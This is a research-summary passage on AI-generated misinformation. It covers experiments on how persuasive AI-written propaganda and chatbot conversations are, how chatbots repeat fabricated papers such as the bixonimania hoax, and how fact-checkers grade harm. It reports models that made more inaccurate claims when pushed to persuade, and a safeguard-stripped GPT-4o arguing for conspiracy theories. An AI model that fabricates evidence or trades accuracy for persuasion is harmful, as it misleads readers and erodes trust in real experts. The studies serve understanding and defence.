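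A visible withdrawal notice may work better than silent deletion, because a search tool that finds the page will also find the warning. The page for *Bixonimania* now has "Withdrawn" before the title and a note that the content was fabricated. The notice appeared on April 10, 2026, three days after *Nature*'s article and nearly two years after the preprint. The notice doesn't correct copies on other sites, so the list of addresses from the first search is also useful for finding those.

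Publishing a correction gives search tools another source to find. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, has tested the effect since February 2026 by asking chatbots about a claim before and after it publishes a fact-check. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. In several cases the chatbots later gave correct answers, often citing the fact-check. All the models that had called a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window real later answered correctly. But two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission, and Grok corrected one error about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

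These results may not apply to documents, since most of the claims concerned pictures and videos. Full Fact also accessed the chatbots through a developer interface. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said its public website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tested them.

AI tools can also favor a detailed false story over a less detailed denial. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* describes a test by the software company Ahrefs, which invented a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei and planted conflicting stories about it. Nearly all of the eight AI tools used the planted stories, even though Xarumei's own website denied them. The test was somewhat unfair because Xarumei had no history to mark its website as more reliable than the other sources. Still, a correction that names the false claim, explains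 how someone checked it and gives the right information is more useful to a search tool than a bare denial.

The correction should use the document's exact title and invented terms, so that the same search finds both. It will probably work better on a site that search engines and chatbots already cite than on a new blog. Correcting a claim is easiest when almost nobody else has written about it. After *Nature* exposed bixonimania, several chatbots began to describe it as invented, and there is now more text online about the hoax than there was about the disease. A fake paper on a popular subject such as cancer diets would be harder to correct, because a chatbot can repeat its claim in answer to a general question that doesn't bring up the correction.

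## Measuring whether readers believe it

A screenshot of the food-delivery post had more than 36 million views on X, but nobody knows how many viewers believed it. Some must have scrolled past, and others already thought that delivery companies behaved this way. Upvotes don't measure belief either, since people also upvote things that amuse or anger them. To find out whether a text changes beliefs, researchers have to control who reads it, so most of the evidence comes from survey experiments.

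### The standard experiment

In the basic design, a computer picks at random which participants read the text. The others, the control group, read nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions about the claim. Random assignment should make the groups similar in age, politics and earlier beliefs. If their answers then differ by more than luck would explain, the text is probably the cause. Some researchers also ask about the claim beforehand, which shows how much each person's belief changed but may reveal the study's purpose.

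*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) used this design with 8,221 American adults in December 2021. The researchers took six short articles from covert propaganda campaigns linked to Iran or Russia and had GPT-3, an early language model, write three new articles on each topic. Participants rated the main claims on four of the topics without reading an article, then read articles on the other two and rated those claims. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US border with Mexico.

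Among people who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda.

### Reading the size of an effect

The GPT-3 articles therefore raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points. This is a net figure, so out of 100 readers, for example, 25 could have come to agree and 6 could have stopped agreeing.

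Many studies report an average on a scale instead. A rise of five points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by five points, or that one reader in ten moved by 50. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

*d* = (average of readers − average of control group) / standard deviation

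If readers average 3.8 on a five-point scale, the control group averages 3.4 and the standard deviation is 0.9, *d* is 0.44. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader would score higher than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

An experiment needs many participants to detect a small effect reliably. If about half of people agree with a claim, an experiment with 500 people in each group has a margin of error of about six points, so it can't reliably tell a five-point effect from none. Detecting a five-point effect four times out of five takes about 1,570 people in each group.

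### Machine-written and human-written text

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked 697 people to judge whether tweets about topics such as vaccines and 5G were true or false. Participants recognized 92% of the false tweets written by people and 89% of those written by GPT-3. This small gap was the evidence that GPT-3 "disinforms" better. The gap was larger for accurate tweets, where participants recognized 84% of GPT-3's as true but only 72% of those written by people. The study measured how well people spot falsehoods when asked to, and it had no control group to show whether the tweets changed beliefs.

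In the study by Goldstein and colleagues, the original propaganda was slightly more persuasive than GPT-3's articles, but two of the 18 GPT-3 articles failed to make the intended point. Without those two, the difference was small enough to be chance. With better prompts and only the most persuasive article on each topic, 52.7% of readers agreed with the intended point. That figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same answers to choose the most persuasive articles and to measure agreement.

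Later work has also found little difference between AI-generated and human-written messages. *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026) showed headlines about the war in Ukraine to 27,000 people in 27 European countries. Participants rated 47% of the AI-generated headlines and 44% of the human-written ones as mostly or completely real. Whether the news was true mattered more, with 57% of real headlines and 34% of fake ones getting that rating. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that directly compared AI-generated and human-written messages. The average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

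Machine authorship makes little difference to how many readers believe a single text, and its main benefit to a forger is lower cost.

### Conversations and dense claims

Conversation may be different. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in that setting. The largest study of how AI persuades in conversation is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a version of which later appeared in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average.

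Some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of talking with it. On a 100-point scale, conversation moved opinions further than the written message did, by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the written messages moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. The 7-point figure is more relevant to a document that someone reads on Facebook, unless the reader then discusses the document with a chatbot that argues for it.

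Hackenburg and colleagues also compared instructions for the models. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, making it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Telling it to make moral appeals worked less well than the simple instruction. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than a point.

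The more persuasive models were often less accurate. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, 78% of them accurate. A conversation designed to be as persuasive as possible would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

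This experiment provides some of the best evidence, though indirect, that a long document full of statistics could persuade people who never check them. It randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also change an argument's tone or structure. Readers can also stop partway through a dense report, whereas a chatbot delivers its claims a few at a time and answers objections.

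### Whether the claims have to be true

The inaccurate claims may not be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. The test was fairly weak, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that false claims made a model's case for conspiracy theories more persuasive. The researchers recruited 3,996 Americans, asked each for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version raised belief nearly as much, by 11.9 points. When the researchers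 told this version to use only accurate arguments, the increase fell to 4.6 points.

The two findings are compatible. Someone arguing about tax policy can find accurate facts for either side, but few accurate facts support a false conspiracy theory. An invented cancer cure is more like the conspiracy theory, so fabricated trials and statistics probably add a good deal to its appeal. But accurate facts can also mislead. When the model was told to make only true claims, 6% of its claims were clearly false, yet belief in the theories, most of which were false, still rose. A fact-checker who verifies each sentence separately could miss this kind of deception.

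The 13.6-point rise equals 1.19 standard deviations. It looks so large partly because the study recruited only people who were unsure, so their starting answers clustered near the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. In a group with a standard deviation of 25 points, the same rise would be 0.54 standard deviations. Safeguards vary by model, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory.

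### How long the effect lasts

Most experiments measure belief within minutes of exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. That is a lasting change for a nine-minute conversation, but the finding may not apply to articles, which people read with less involvement.

A correction can remove the effect much sooner. Costello and colleagues had a second chatbot correct the false claims immediately afterward. Belief then dropped by 19.2 points in the group that had talked to the model without safeguards, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. These participants learned directly that the first chatbot had misled them and got a rebuttal written for their own conversation, which few readers of a viral document get.

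### Scientific references and trust in science

*Misplaced trust* (O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin, 2021) tested whether scientific references make a false story more believable. In the first two experiments, Americans read that a government laboratory had created the fictional "Valza Virus" as a weapon. One version cited scientists at well-known universities and described their studies, while the other cited activists. A third experiment used claims that genetically modified food causes tumors. The table shows average belief on a five-point scale, where "high" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below the average trust in science.

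| Experiment | High trust, scientists cited | High trust, activists cited | Low trust, scientists cited | Low trust, activists cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus, 532 people | 3.77 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| Virus, 472 people | 3.48 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| Modified food, 605 people | 3.59 | 2.98 | 3.96 | 3.77 |

In the pooled results of the three experiments, scientific references raised belief by 0.50 standard deviations among people with high trust in science and made no clear difference among people with low trust. The references had a similar effect on whether people voted to share the article. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that trust in science makes people vulnerable to pseudoscience.

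The averages suggest a narrower conclusion. People with high trust were more skeptical of the activists' version than people with low trust were, and the scientific references removed most of that difference. Even when the false story cited scientists, people with high trust didn't believe it more than people with low trust did. The researchers measured trust instead of assigning it at random, and did so after participants had read the article, so some other difference between the groups could explain part of the pattern.

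The fourth experiment tested prompts that might reduce belief. Before reading about modified food, one group named three cases in which people needed to use their own judgment instead of believing whatever the media or someone else told them. Another group named three ways science had benefited humanity, and a control group named three interesting landscapes. Among the 382 people who passed an attention check, average belief was 3.23 in the judgment group, 3.40 in the science group and 3.54 in the control group. Only the judgment group's average differed reliably from the control group's.

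That prompt lowered belief whether or not the article cited scientists. But every article was false, so the experiment can't show whether the prompt helps people tell good science from bad or makes them doubt everything. It also doesn't show that a general warning would work, and *Quantifying the Effects of Fake News on Behavior* reports that general warnings about misinformation had no effect on how people responded to fake stories about COVID-19. The difference may be that coming up with examples takes more thought than reading a warning.

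In all three earlier experiments, people who knew more about research methods tended to believe what they read less. In the third, however, the scientific references also affected these people more. The article in that experiment described a real study of mice that a journal had published and later retracted. These readers apparently recognized the features of good evidence but didn't know about the retraction.

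O'Brien and colleagues changed the people cited and the description of their research at the same time, so the experiments don't show which change mattered more. Ulsperger and colleagues found that an academic byline alone had little effect.

### AI-written health and science texts

Scientific vocabulary doesn't always make false claims more believable. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) had 99 Polish students each read one GPT-4 dialogue about exercise and mental health. The accurate dialogue scored 5.30 for credibility on a seven-point scale. One with false claims about "detoxifying" the brain scored 3.73, and one that described muscles producing electromagnetic fields which "realign neural pathways" scored 3.36, which was not reliably lower than 3.73. The students were no less willing to share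 the false dialogues than the accurate one, but with 33 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

The format also affects credibility. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people true and false medical information presented as a chatbot's answer, a news article or a forum post. People generally told true from false, but found the false information more credible as a chatbot's answer or forum post than as an article. A false claim may therefore gain credibility when a chatbot repeats it from a document.

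Repeated rewriting can have a similar effect. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI models rewrote texts about artificial sweeteners roughly a hundred times in succession. Readers rated the final versions half a point to a full point more credible than the originals on a seven-point scale, but their intentions did not change correspondingly.

Evidence on fake authority in AI-written health news is thin. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites an experiment by Xie and Li in which 120 people had more trouble detecting such news when it came from an authoritative source.

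Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of a pseudo-expert document in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. They asked ChatGPT for misleading arguments that cutting taxes for the rich benefits everyone, with invented experts and statistics. One argument cited a Professor Michael Roberts, whose research had supposedly shown that tax incentives raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. They put the seven most persuasive arguments into a 366-word article.

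The published test results imply that the article raised agreement by about 0.85 standard deviations when it carried ChatGPT's name and 0.66 when it carried a human author's. This difference could be due to chance, which is consistent with *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026). An earlier one-sided ChatGPT article without the invented experts raised agreement by about 0.64 standard deviations under ChatGPT's name. The fake evidence may explain the later article's larger effect, but the two articles also differed in length, structure and wording, and different people read them.

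A 77-word correction after the article removed less than half of the effect. When readers were also warned beforehand that AI tends to invent evidence, the researchers could not distinguish their agreement from the control group's. The best estimate is that an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations remained, although the researchers describe the influence as eliminated.

### From an effect to a number of people

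An effect size says nothing about scale until someone multiplies it by an audience. If a post has *V* views, a share *r* of viewers read the document, and reading it raises the share who believe the claim by *e*, then

additional believers = *V* × *r* × *e*.

If a post gets one million views, 30% of viewers read it, and reading it raises the share who believe the claim by five percentage points, the formula gives 1,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 15,000 additional believers. It overcounts if people see the post twice, because it treats every view as a different person. A five-point rise in an average on a 100-point scale can't be used directly, because the formula requires a change in the *share* of people who believe the claim.

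All of these inputs are illustrative. The next table changes them.

| Assumption changed | Additional believers |
|---|---|
| None | 15,000 |
| 3% of viewers read it, not 30% | 1,500 |
| Half of the readers already believed it | 7,500 |
| 40% of the effect remains after a month | 6,000 |
| All three of these changes | 300 |
| 19-point rise, as with the GPT-3 propaganda | 57,000 |

The attention figure matters most and is the least certain. A post's view count normally doesn't show how many people opened a linked paper, and not everyone who opened it would read past the abstract. The 30% figure may suit a short caption that states the claim, but a realistic figure for a 40-page report could be well below 3%.

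Prior belief matters because a document can't convert someone who already agrees. The table row assumes the five-point rise comes from an experiment on people who didn't yet believe the claim. Followers of a page that sells supplements are probably more receptive than a typical survey sample, so more of them will already believe it. The document may still make existing believers more certain or more likely to buy something, but the formula doesn't count those effects.

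To account for decay, the table uses roughly the share of the effect that remained in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Seeing the same claim again could offset some of that decay, because repetition tends to make a statement seem truer, as the psychologists who ran the COVID-19 study point out in Nieman Lab (2021). Their participants read each fake story only once, whereas a network that posts one story on thirty pages gives readers several chances to see it.

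### From the survey to the feed

Survey experiments make people pay attention. Spearing and colleagues kept each page on the screen for a minimum time, about a tenth of a second per word, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to talk about politics. People scrolling through Facebook have neither reason to keep reading. The average effect on everyone who comes across a document must therefore be smaller than the effect on people who read it, unless most of the persuasion comes from the post's headline.

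Participants also read the documents without comments or rival sources. On Facebook, a skeptical reply or a search result might stop someone from believing a document, but comments can also reinforce that belief. Most commenters on the Dutch pages agreed with the right-leaning posts, and a false doctor's followers thank him for his advice. An experiment without comments could therefore overstate or understate a document's effect, depending on the page.

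People who agree with a claim right after reading it may not believe it. Goldstein and colleagues asked about obscure topics, so many participants probably knew little about them beyond the article they had just read. Only 38.7% found the original propaganda trustworthy, yet 47.4% agreed with its main claim. Some of those who agreed may have been repeating the only information they had.

Evidence from outside surveys mostly points to smaller effects. In *Evaluating real-world effects of one-off fake news exposure*, Greene, Brassil and colleagues (2025) showed people an invented news story about food contamination. The story had no significant effect on their attitudes, or on how much of the food 143 of them ate at a later laboratory tasting, though that group is too small to rule out a modest effect. In another of their experiments, misinformation about climate change reduced signatures on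 an online petition but did not affect two other kinds of behavior. The earlier COVID-19 study found that one fake story about a contact-tracing app reduced willingness to download it by 5%.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI can also have sizable effects on behavior, including signing real petitions. But *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which two months of hidden persuasion barely changed people's politics. Political views are often long-standing, so this result may not apply to a new claim about an unfamiliar supplement. It is still a strong reason not to assume that a ten-point effect in a survey would carry over to daily life.

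### The experiment nobody has run

No study appears to have measured whether readers believe the main claim of a whole pseudo-expert document, with an author, institution, methods section, charts, reference list and DOI. Spearing and colleagues used a one-page article, and O'Brien and colleagues imitated posts on websites. Hackenburg and colleagues used 200-word political arguments that were not presented as research. Estimates of belief in a fake clinical trial or leaked report are therefore extrapolated from shorter texts on other subjects.

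The reason is partly ethical. Spearing and colleagues chose economics partly to avoid exposing people to health misinformation that could harm them directly. Researchers can reduce the risk by inventing a disease, as O'Brien and colleagues did with the Valza Virus, and by correcting the claim afterward.

A useful experiment would compare the full document with a plain statement of the same claim, using a true and a false version of each, plus a control group. Detecting a five-point effect would take about 7,850 people in all five groups combined, fewer than Goldstein and colleagues recruited. If participants can scroll past the document, as they would on Facebook, and only 30% read it, a five-point effect on readers becomes 1.5 points across the whole group. Detecting that takes about 17,400 people per group, or 87,000 in all.

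## Judging the harm to public understanding

Even an experiment with 87,000 people would show only what individual readers believe. Public knowledge also depends on trust, because nobody can personally check most of what they know. Parents accept that the measles vaccine works because they trust doctors, who in turn trust researchers whose trials they never saw. Pseudo-expert documents can damage this arrangement in four ways. People may act on a false belief, or they may stop trusting genuine experts. Liars may find it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. And reporters, reviewers and fact-checkers lose time dealing with the documents.

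### False beliefs that people act on

The clearest precedent is a human-written paper that the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 1998. It described 12 children and suggested a link between autism and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The share of English two-year-olds given the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04. The journal retracted the paper in 2010, after an inquiry found that Wakefield had misreported how he selected the children. One bad paper can therefore affect a whole country's health, although this one came from a real hospital and received years of newspaper coverage.

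No machine-written document is known to have done anything similar. The closest case involves a chatbot's answer. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had consulted ChatGPT and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He spent three weeks in the hospital with bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't confirm what the chatbot had told him.

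Most experiments measure belief, so they don't fill this gap. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* describes a meta-analysis of 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants, but the meta-analysis covers how well people evaluate information, not what they do afterward. The fake doctors' followers thanked them for their advice, and nobody seems to have checked whether any of those followers gave up a treatment. There is little evidence of harm to health, but a tiny effect matters most here, because even one person who abandons cancer treatment may die.

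### Distrust of genuine experts

People already tend to be too skeptical of true news, though they are good at spotting false news. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite a meta-analysis that found this pattern among more than 194,000 participants across 40 countries.

This matters because most of what people read is accurate. Suppose someone reads 95 accurate articles and 5 false ones, and believes 80% of the accurate ones and 30% of the false ones. That person makes about 20 mistakes, nearly all of them by rejecting something true. If more convincing fakes double belief in the false articles to 60%, the total rises to 22. If general suspicion lowers belief in the accurate articles from 80% to 70%, it rises to 30. (The sum treats all mistakes as equal, and believing in a fake cancer cure may cost more than doubting ten true reports.)

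Some evidence suggests that suspicion is spreading, at least in politics. Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026) includes a YouGov poll in which 80% of British adults said they were concerned about political misinformation. Of those, 48% said it had affected their trust in political institutions over the past year, and 27% said it had affected how likely they were to vote. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and the question covered misinformation of every kind, so the poll can't show that machine-written documents have made anyone trust doctors less.

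Honest institutions can also lose public trust. Full Fact cites research in which news organizations' retractions made readers' beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet. A content farm avoids this loss by never correcting anything. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* describes how a company run by three Australian brothers bought dozens of legitimate news publications and published thousands of articles under more than 50 author names, which it later admitted "did not identify real people". Readers who had trusted one of those publications for years now have a reason to doubt other publications, even those with real reporters.

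### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars get once everyone knows evidence can be faked. They can claim that a genuine recording or document is fake and hope that enough people believe them.

In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that photographs of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at a Detroit airport were AI-generated. Thousands of people had seen the crowd, and journalists had taken their own pictures (Atlantic Council, 2024). One viral argument was that the side of Harris's plane didn't reflect the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it. Real people can also be accused of being fake. In May 2026 Full Fact checked claims that a newly elected British councillor did not exist, including a post with more than 380,000 views, but the councillor was real. Anyone who has learned to look for ghost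 authors could make the same mistake about a real person with little online presence.

The best experimental evidence comes from five studies of more than 15,000 American adults by the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. Politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation kept more support than those who apologized or said nothing. The tactic worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video. Video may offer less protection now, because fake videos have become much more common since the studies were run.

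Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, accept that the tactic can have some effect but argue that it doesn't depend on AI. Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before ChatGPT, and they think partisanship and existing trust in the accuser matter more than the technology. That is probably right for a famous politician but less convincing for an anonymous leak, which has to persuade people without a known source. If half of all leaked reports were fakes, a reader who couldn't tell them apart would have good reason to doubt the genuine ones too. A company accused by a real whistleblower can now cite the food-delivery hoax, and if the whistleblower used a chatbot to disguise their style, a detector's flag will seem to support the company.

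### Time taken from the people who check

Harm to public understanding is the easiest to observe. Full Fact suspected AI involvement in the content examined in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024, and in at least 27 in October 2025. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) puts AI-generated false content at nearly a quarter of everything the organization checks. These figures show where the staff's time goes, but not how common such content is, because fact-checkers choose their cases.

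Some of that time would otherwise go to more ordinary problems. In Full Fact's experience, misleading use of genuine information, such as a statistic without a baseline, is more common than fabrication. Documents are particularly slow to check. A fake article in the *Guardian*'s style, supposedly by the then home secretary Yvette Cooper, required confirmation from people who don't always answer quickly. Peer reviewers have a related problem, because researchers post more papers once they start using language models.

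Nobody has measured how much the public loses when a fact-checker spends a day on a fake and leaves another claim unchecked.

### The Full Fact and Westminster study

Full Fact and the University of Westminster have made the most systematic attempt so far to grade the harm from individual pieces of AI misinformation. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* covers 112 pieces of content generated or altered by AI that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026 and were viewed tens of millions of times in Britain.

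The method comes from Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a former journalist who founded the fact-checking organization Africa Check and derived it from 250 examples of false information in Africa. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* sets out its three questions:

1. Would someone who believed the claim have a substantively false understanding of the facts?
2. Do enough people believe it to cause the consequence in question?
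3. Do those people have the ability and the motivation to act on it, now or after hearing it repeated?

The second question has no fixed threshold. One believer is enough for harm if the claim is about a false medicine, while a claim urging a boycott of a business may need thousands.

Of the 112 pieces, 94 were substantively false or misleading and 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. The researchers judged that 46 (41%) had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm and 66 (59%) had little or none. The possible harms included vigilante violence, scams, damaged health and belief in dangerous conspiracy theories.

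The study rated 46 pieces as potentially harmful but did not establish that they caused harm. It lists 58 possible outcomes because one piece can have several. Of these, 39 would affect a large part of society or all of it, for example through unrest, political attitudes or climate policy. Such effects are the hardest to trace to a single video. Only eight concerned individuals outside any particular group, such as people who lose money to a scam or follow false health advice, and these harms would be much easier to confirm.

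The grades also depend on who gives them. Full Fact helped develop the tools, and researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who evaluated an earlier trial warned that it is difficult for different people and organizations to apply the model consistently. The 112 pieces were not a random sample, so the harmful share of all AI misinformation may differ from 41%. They also cannot support the study's opening claim that more people in Britain are exposed to such material than ever before.

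### Why a study of videos says little about text

The study's examples are videos, audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots. It does not list fake research papers or leaked reports. Full Fact's page of AI cases had the same emphasis in late November 2026. Its nine recent fact checks all concerned video, including one of an imaginary British Army convoy and one in which Bill Gates appears to predict a billion deaths from water shortages.

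One reason is that AI video is easier to recognize than AI text. Fact-checkers can point to a garbled flag in a video, but a false article usually has no such mark, and they can explain its errors without asking who wrote it. The Community Notes data from X had the same bias. Some of the remaining three-quarters of Full Fact's work may therefore involve machine-written text that nobody identified.

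The division between pictures and text isn't always clear. Full Fact also investigated Facebook pages that paired eye-catching AI photographs with captions telling invented stories about politicians' kindness. One reader commented, "Lovely story, kind hearts."

Policy has tended to focus on images and video. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, describe a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv that a former French ambassador to Israel shared, and say such examples help explain why policymakers are alarmed about visual misinformation. A pseudo-expert document would probably get a different grade from that video. Fewer people would see it, but it can include doses and directions, and a chatbot can still quote it a year later. The 41% figure shouldn't be applied to text in either direction.

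### The case that the fears are overblown

The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which the British regulator Ofcom set up, accepts that false information causes specific problems, such as fraud, but thinks the threat from overreacting may be even greater. It is more cautious than the parliamentary committee it quotes, which called disinformation and foreign manipulation "an existential threat to the UK".

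Simon, Altay and Mercier gave the fullest version of the skeptical case in 2023. Their main argument is about quantity:

1. More misinformation leads to more consumption only if it was previously scarce or if people wanted more than they could find.
2. It was not scarce. Misinformation was already cheap to make, and most of it went unnoticed.
3. Few people were short of it. A small, very active group consumes most of it, typically people with strong partisan views or little trust in institutions, and they can easily find more.
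4. Attention is limited, so a new post mostly competes with existing ones.
5. Cheaper production will therefore have little effect on how much misinformation people see.

Simon, Altay and Mercier make a separate argument about quality. Forgers could already add scientific-looking references, and most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, where they would never see the result. AI can also improve reliable journalism. If people read 50 reliable articles for every misleading one, making the reliable articles 1% more appealing adds as much reading as making the misleading ones 50% more appealing. The researchers estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading articles 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable ones to give misleading articles the larger gain in reading, and they know of no reason to expect this.

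Simon and Altay returned to the subject after the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted effects did not appear and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered more. They stress that mass persuasion is hard even with a large budget. One campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact.

### How the argument has held up

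The page networks partly support the skeptics. The Vietnamese-run pages posted a huge amount, but their average post got few reactions, as the fourth step predicts. In their sample of websites, Dolezal and colleagues also found no clear rise in false claims as AI text increased, though their test was weak.

The second step looks weaker. Misinformation may have been plentiful in English in 2023, but a company in Hanoi had little reason to employ Dutch writers. Cheap AI-written posts could make posting in a small language profitable, and Justice for Prosperity's count of new Dutch pages nearly tripled in a year. Simon, Altay and Mercier caution that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with strong media. The Netherlands is one of those, so their argument may have more exceptions than they expected.

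In the third step, the skeptics treat demand for misinformation as a taste that some people have. But followers of a fake cardiologist probably want health advice, and followers of a fan page want news about a singer. Far more people want those things than want conspiracy theories, and false posts can satisfy them because they don't know the posts are false. The skeptics could correctly reply that content farms met the same demand before ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that people now read more false health advice in total.

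Chatbot search is a bigger problem for the argument. If a search tool uses a fake paper in its answers, the paper can reach people without first getting attention in a feed. Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned chatbots' mistakes in 2023 but left them out of their main argument because they saw no clear way those mistakes could lead to a significant risk for society. The bixonimania case has since shown one possible way, though not how many people it reaches.

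Elections are also a hard test for persuasion because voters often have decades-old loyalties, whereas few people have a long-standing opinion about a new supplement. Simon and Altay explain that people accept surprising claims, such as those about how continents formed, when they trust the scientists who make them. They also note that repetition stops making a claim seem truer when people distrust its source. A pseudo-expert document is meant to get around both obstacles by imitating a source people trust.

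The skeptics are therefore probably right about the average person, who sees little of this material and changes few opinions because of it. Their argument is much less reassuring about rare but severe harms, such as harm to a patient who follows one fake doctor, or about obscure questions for which a single document can supply the whole answer.

### Grading a single document

A fact-checker with ten suspicious documents needs to know which to deal with first. Cunliffe-Jones's three questions are a starting point, and the fact-checker can grade each document by its reach, its believability, the consequences of acting on its claim, and how easy it is to correct.

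*Reach* means the number of people who come across the claim, including through chatbots. This is easily confused with how much the operator publishes, so CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information, influence and interference* separates effort, exposure and effect. Who reads the claim also matters, so a bad paper read by ten members of a vaccine committee deserves a high grade. Cunliffe-Jones argues in *Fake News* that misinformation that affects policymakers can be as bad as misinformation that affects the public.

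*Believability* depends on the audience as well as the text. For the *consequence*, the fact-checker estimates how many people will act and compares that with how many it takes to cause harm. The earlier formula for additional believers, *V* × *r* × *e*, needs one more factor for this, the share of new believers who act (*a*):

people who act = *V* × *r* × *e* × *a*.

If half of viewers take in the claim, 2% of those come to believe it and 1% of the new believers act, then one view in 10,000 leads to action. At that rate, the fake doctor's video about fruit and cancer, with 19,000 views, would lead about two people to act, and one is enough for serious harm. The screenshot of the food-delivery post, with 36 million views, would lead about 3,600 people to stop ordering, a very small loss for an industry with tens of millions of customers. The percentages are assumptions, but the comparison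 would still hold if they changed by fairly large amounts.

The table grades four documents on the evidence so far. The grades are judgments, and another fact-checker might reasonably change some of them.

| Document | Reach | Believability | Consequence | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake doctor's cancer video | Low | High among followers | Severe if anyone delays treatment | Hard, because followers trust the page |
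| Bixonimania preprints | Unknown, partly through chatbots | Moderate | Usually minor | Easy, because the name is unique |
| Grok 3 climate paper | High | High among people who doubt climate science | Slow, through votes and policy | Moderate, because old claims keep returning |
| Food-delivery post | Very high | High at first | Mild | Fairly easy after the badge failed |

The cancer video should come first, despite having the smallest known audience. Adding up scores for the four factors could rank it too low, because another document's very high score for reach would make up for a trivial consequence. It is safer to look at the consequence first and use reach to choose between documents that could do similar damage.

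*Ease of correction* depends on whether the claim has a distinctive name, whether a repository or journal can attach a warning, and whether the people who saw the claim will see the correction. People who have read a good correction may help it reach others. When Costello and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts after talking to a chatbot, arguments against a conspiracy theory made the posts considerably more accurate, while arguments for the theory had little effect on them. However, these posts never went online.

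The organizations in Cunliffe-Jones's trial graded each claim twice, using seven questions when they chose what to check and 14 after they finished checking. Grading documents twice would catch early mistakes, and having a second person grade some of them independently would show how much the result depends on the grader. A document with a low first grade also needs another review if a chatbot begins to repeat it.

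## Watermarking text at the source

Fact-checkers usually have to judge from the prose whether a machine wrote a document. Watermarking offers a more direct test. The company behind a language model changes how the model picks its words, leaving a statistical pattern that readers can't see but software with the right key can find. EU law now requires AI companies to mark the text their models generate, so several large ones have begun to do this.

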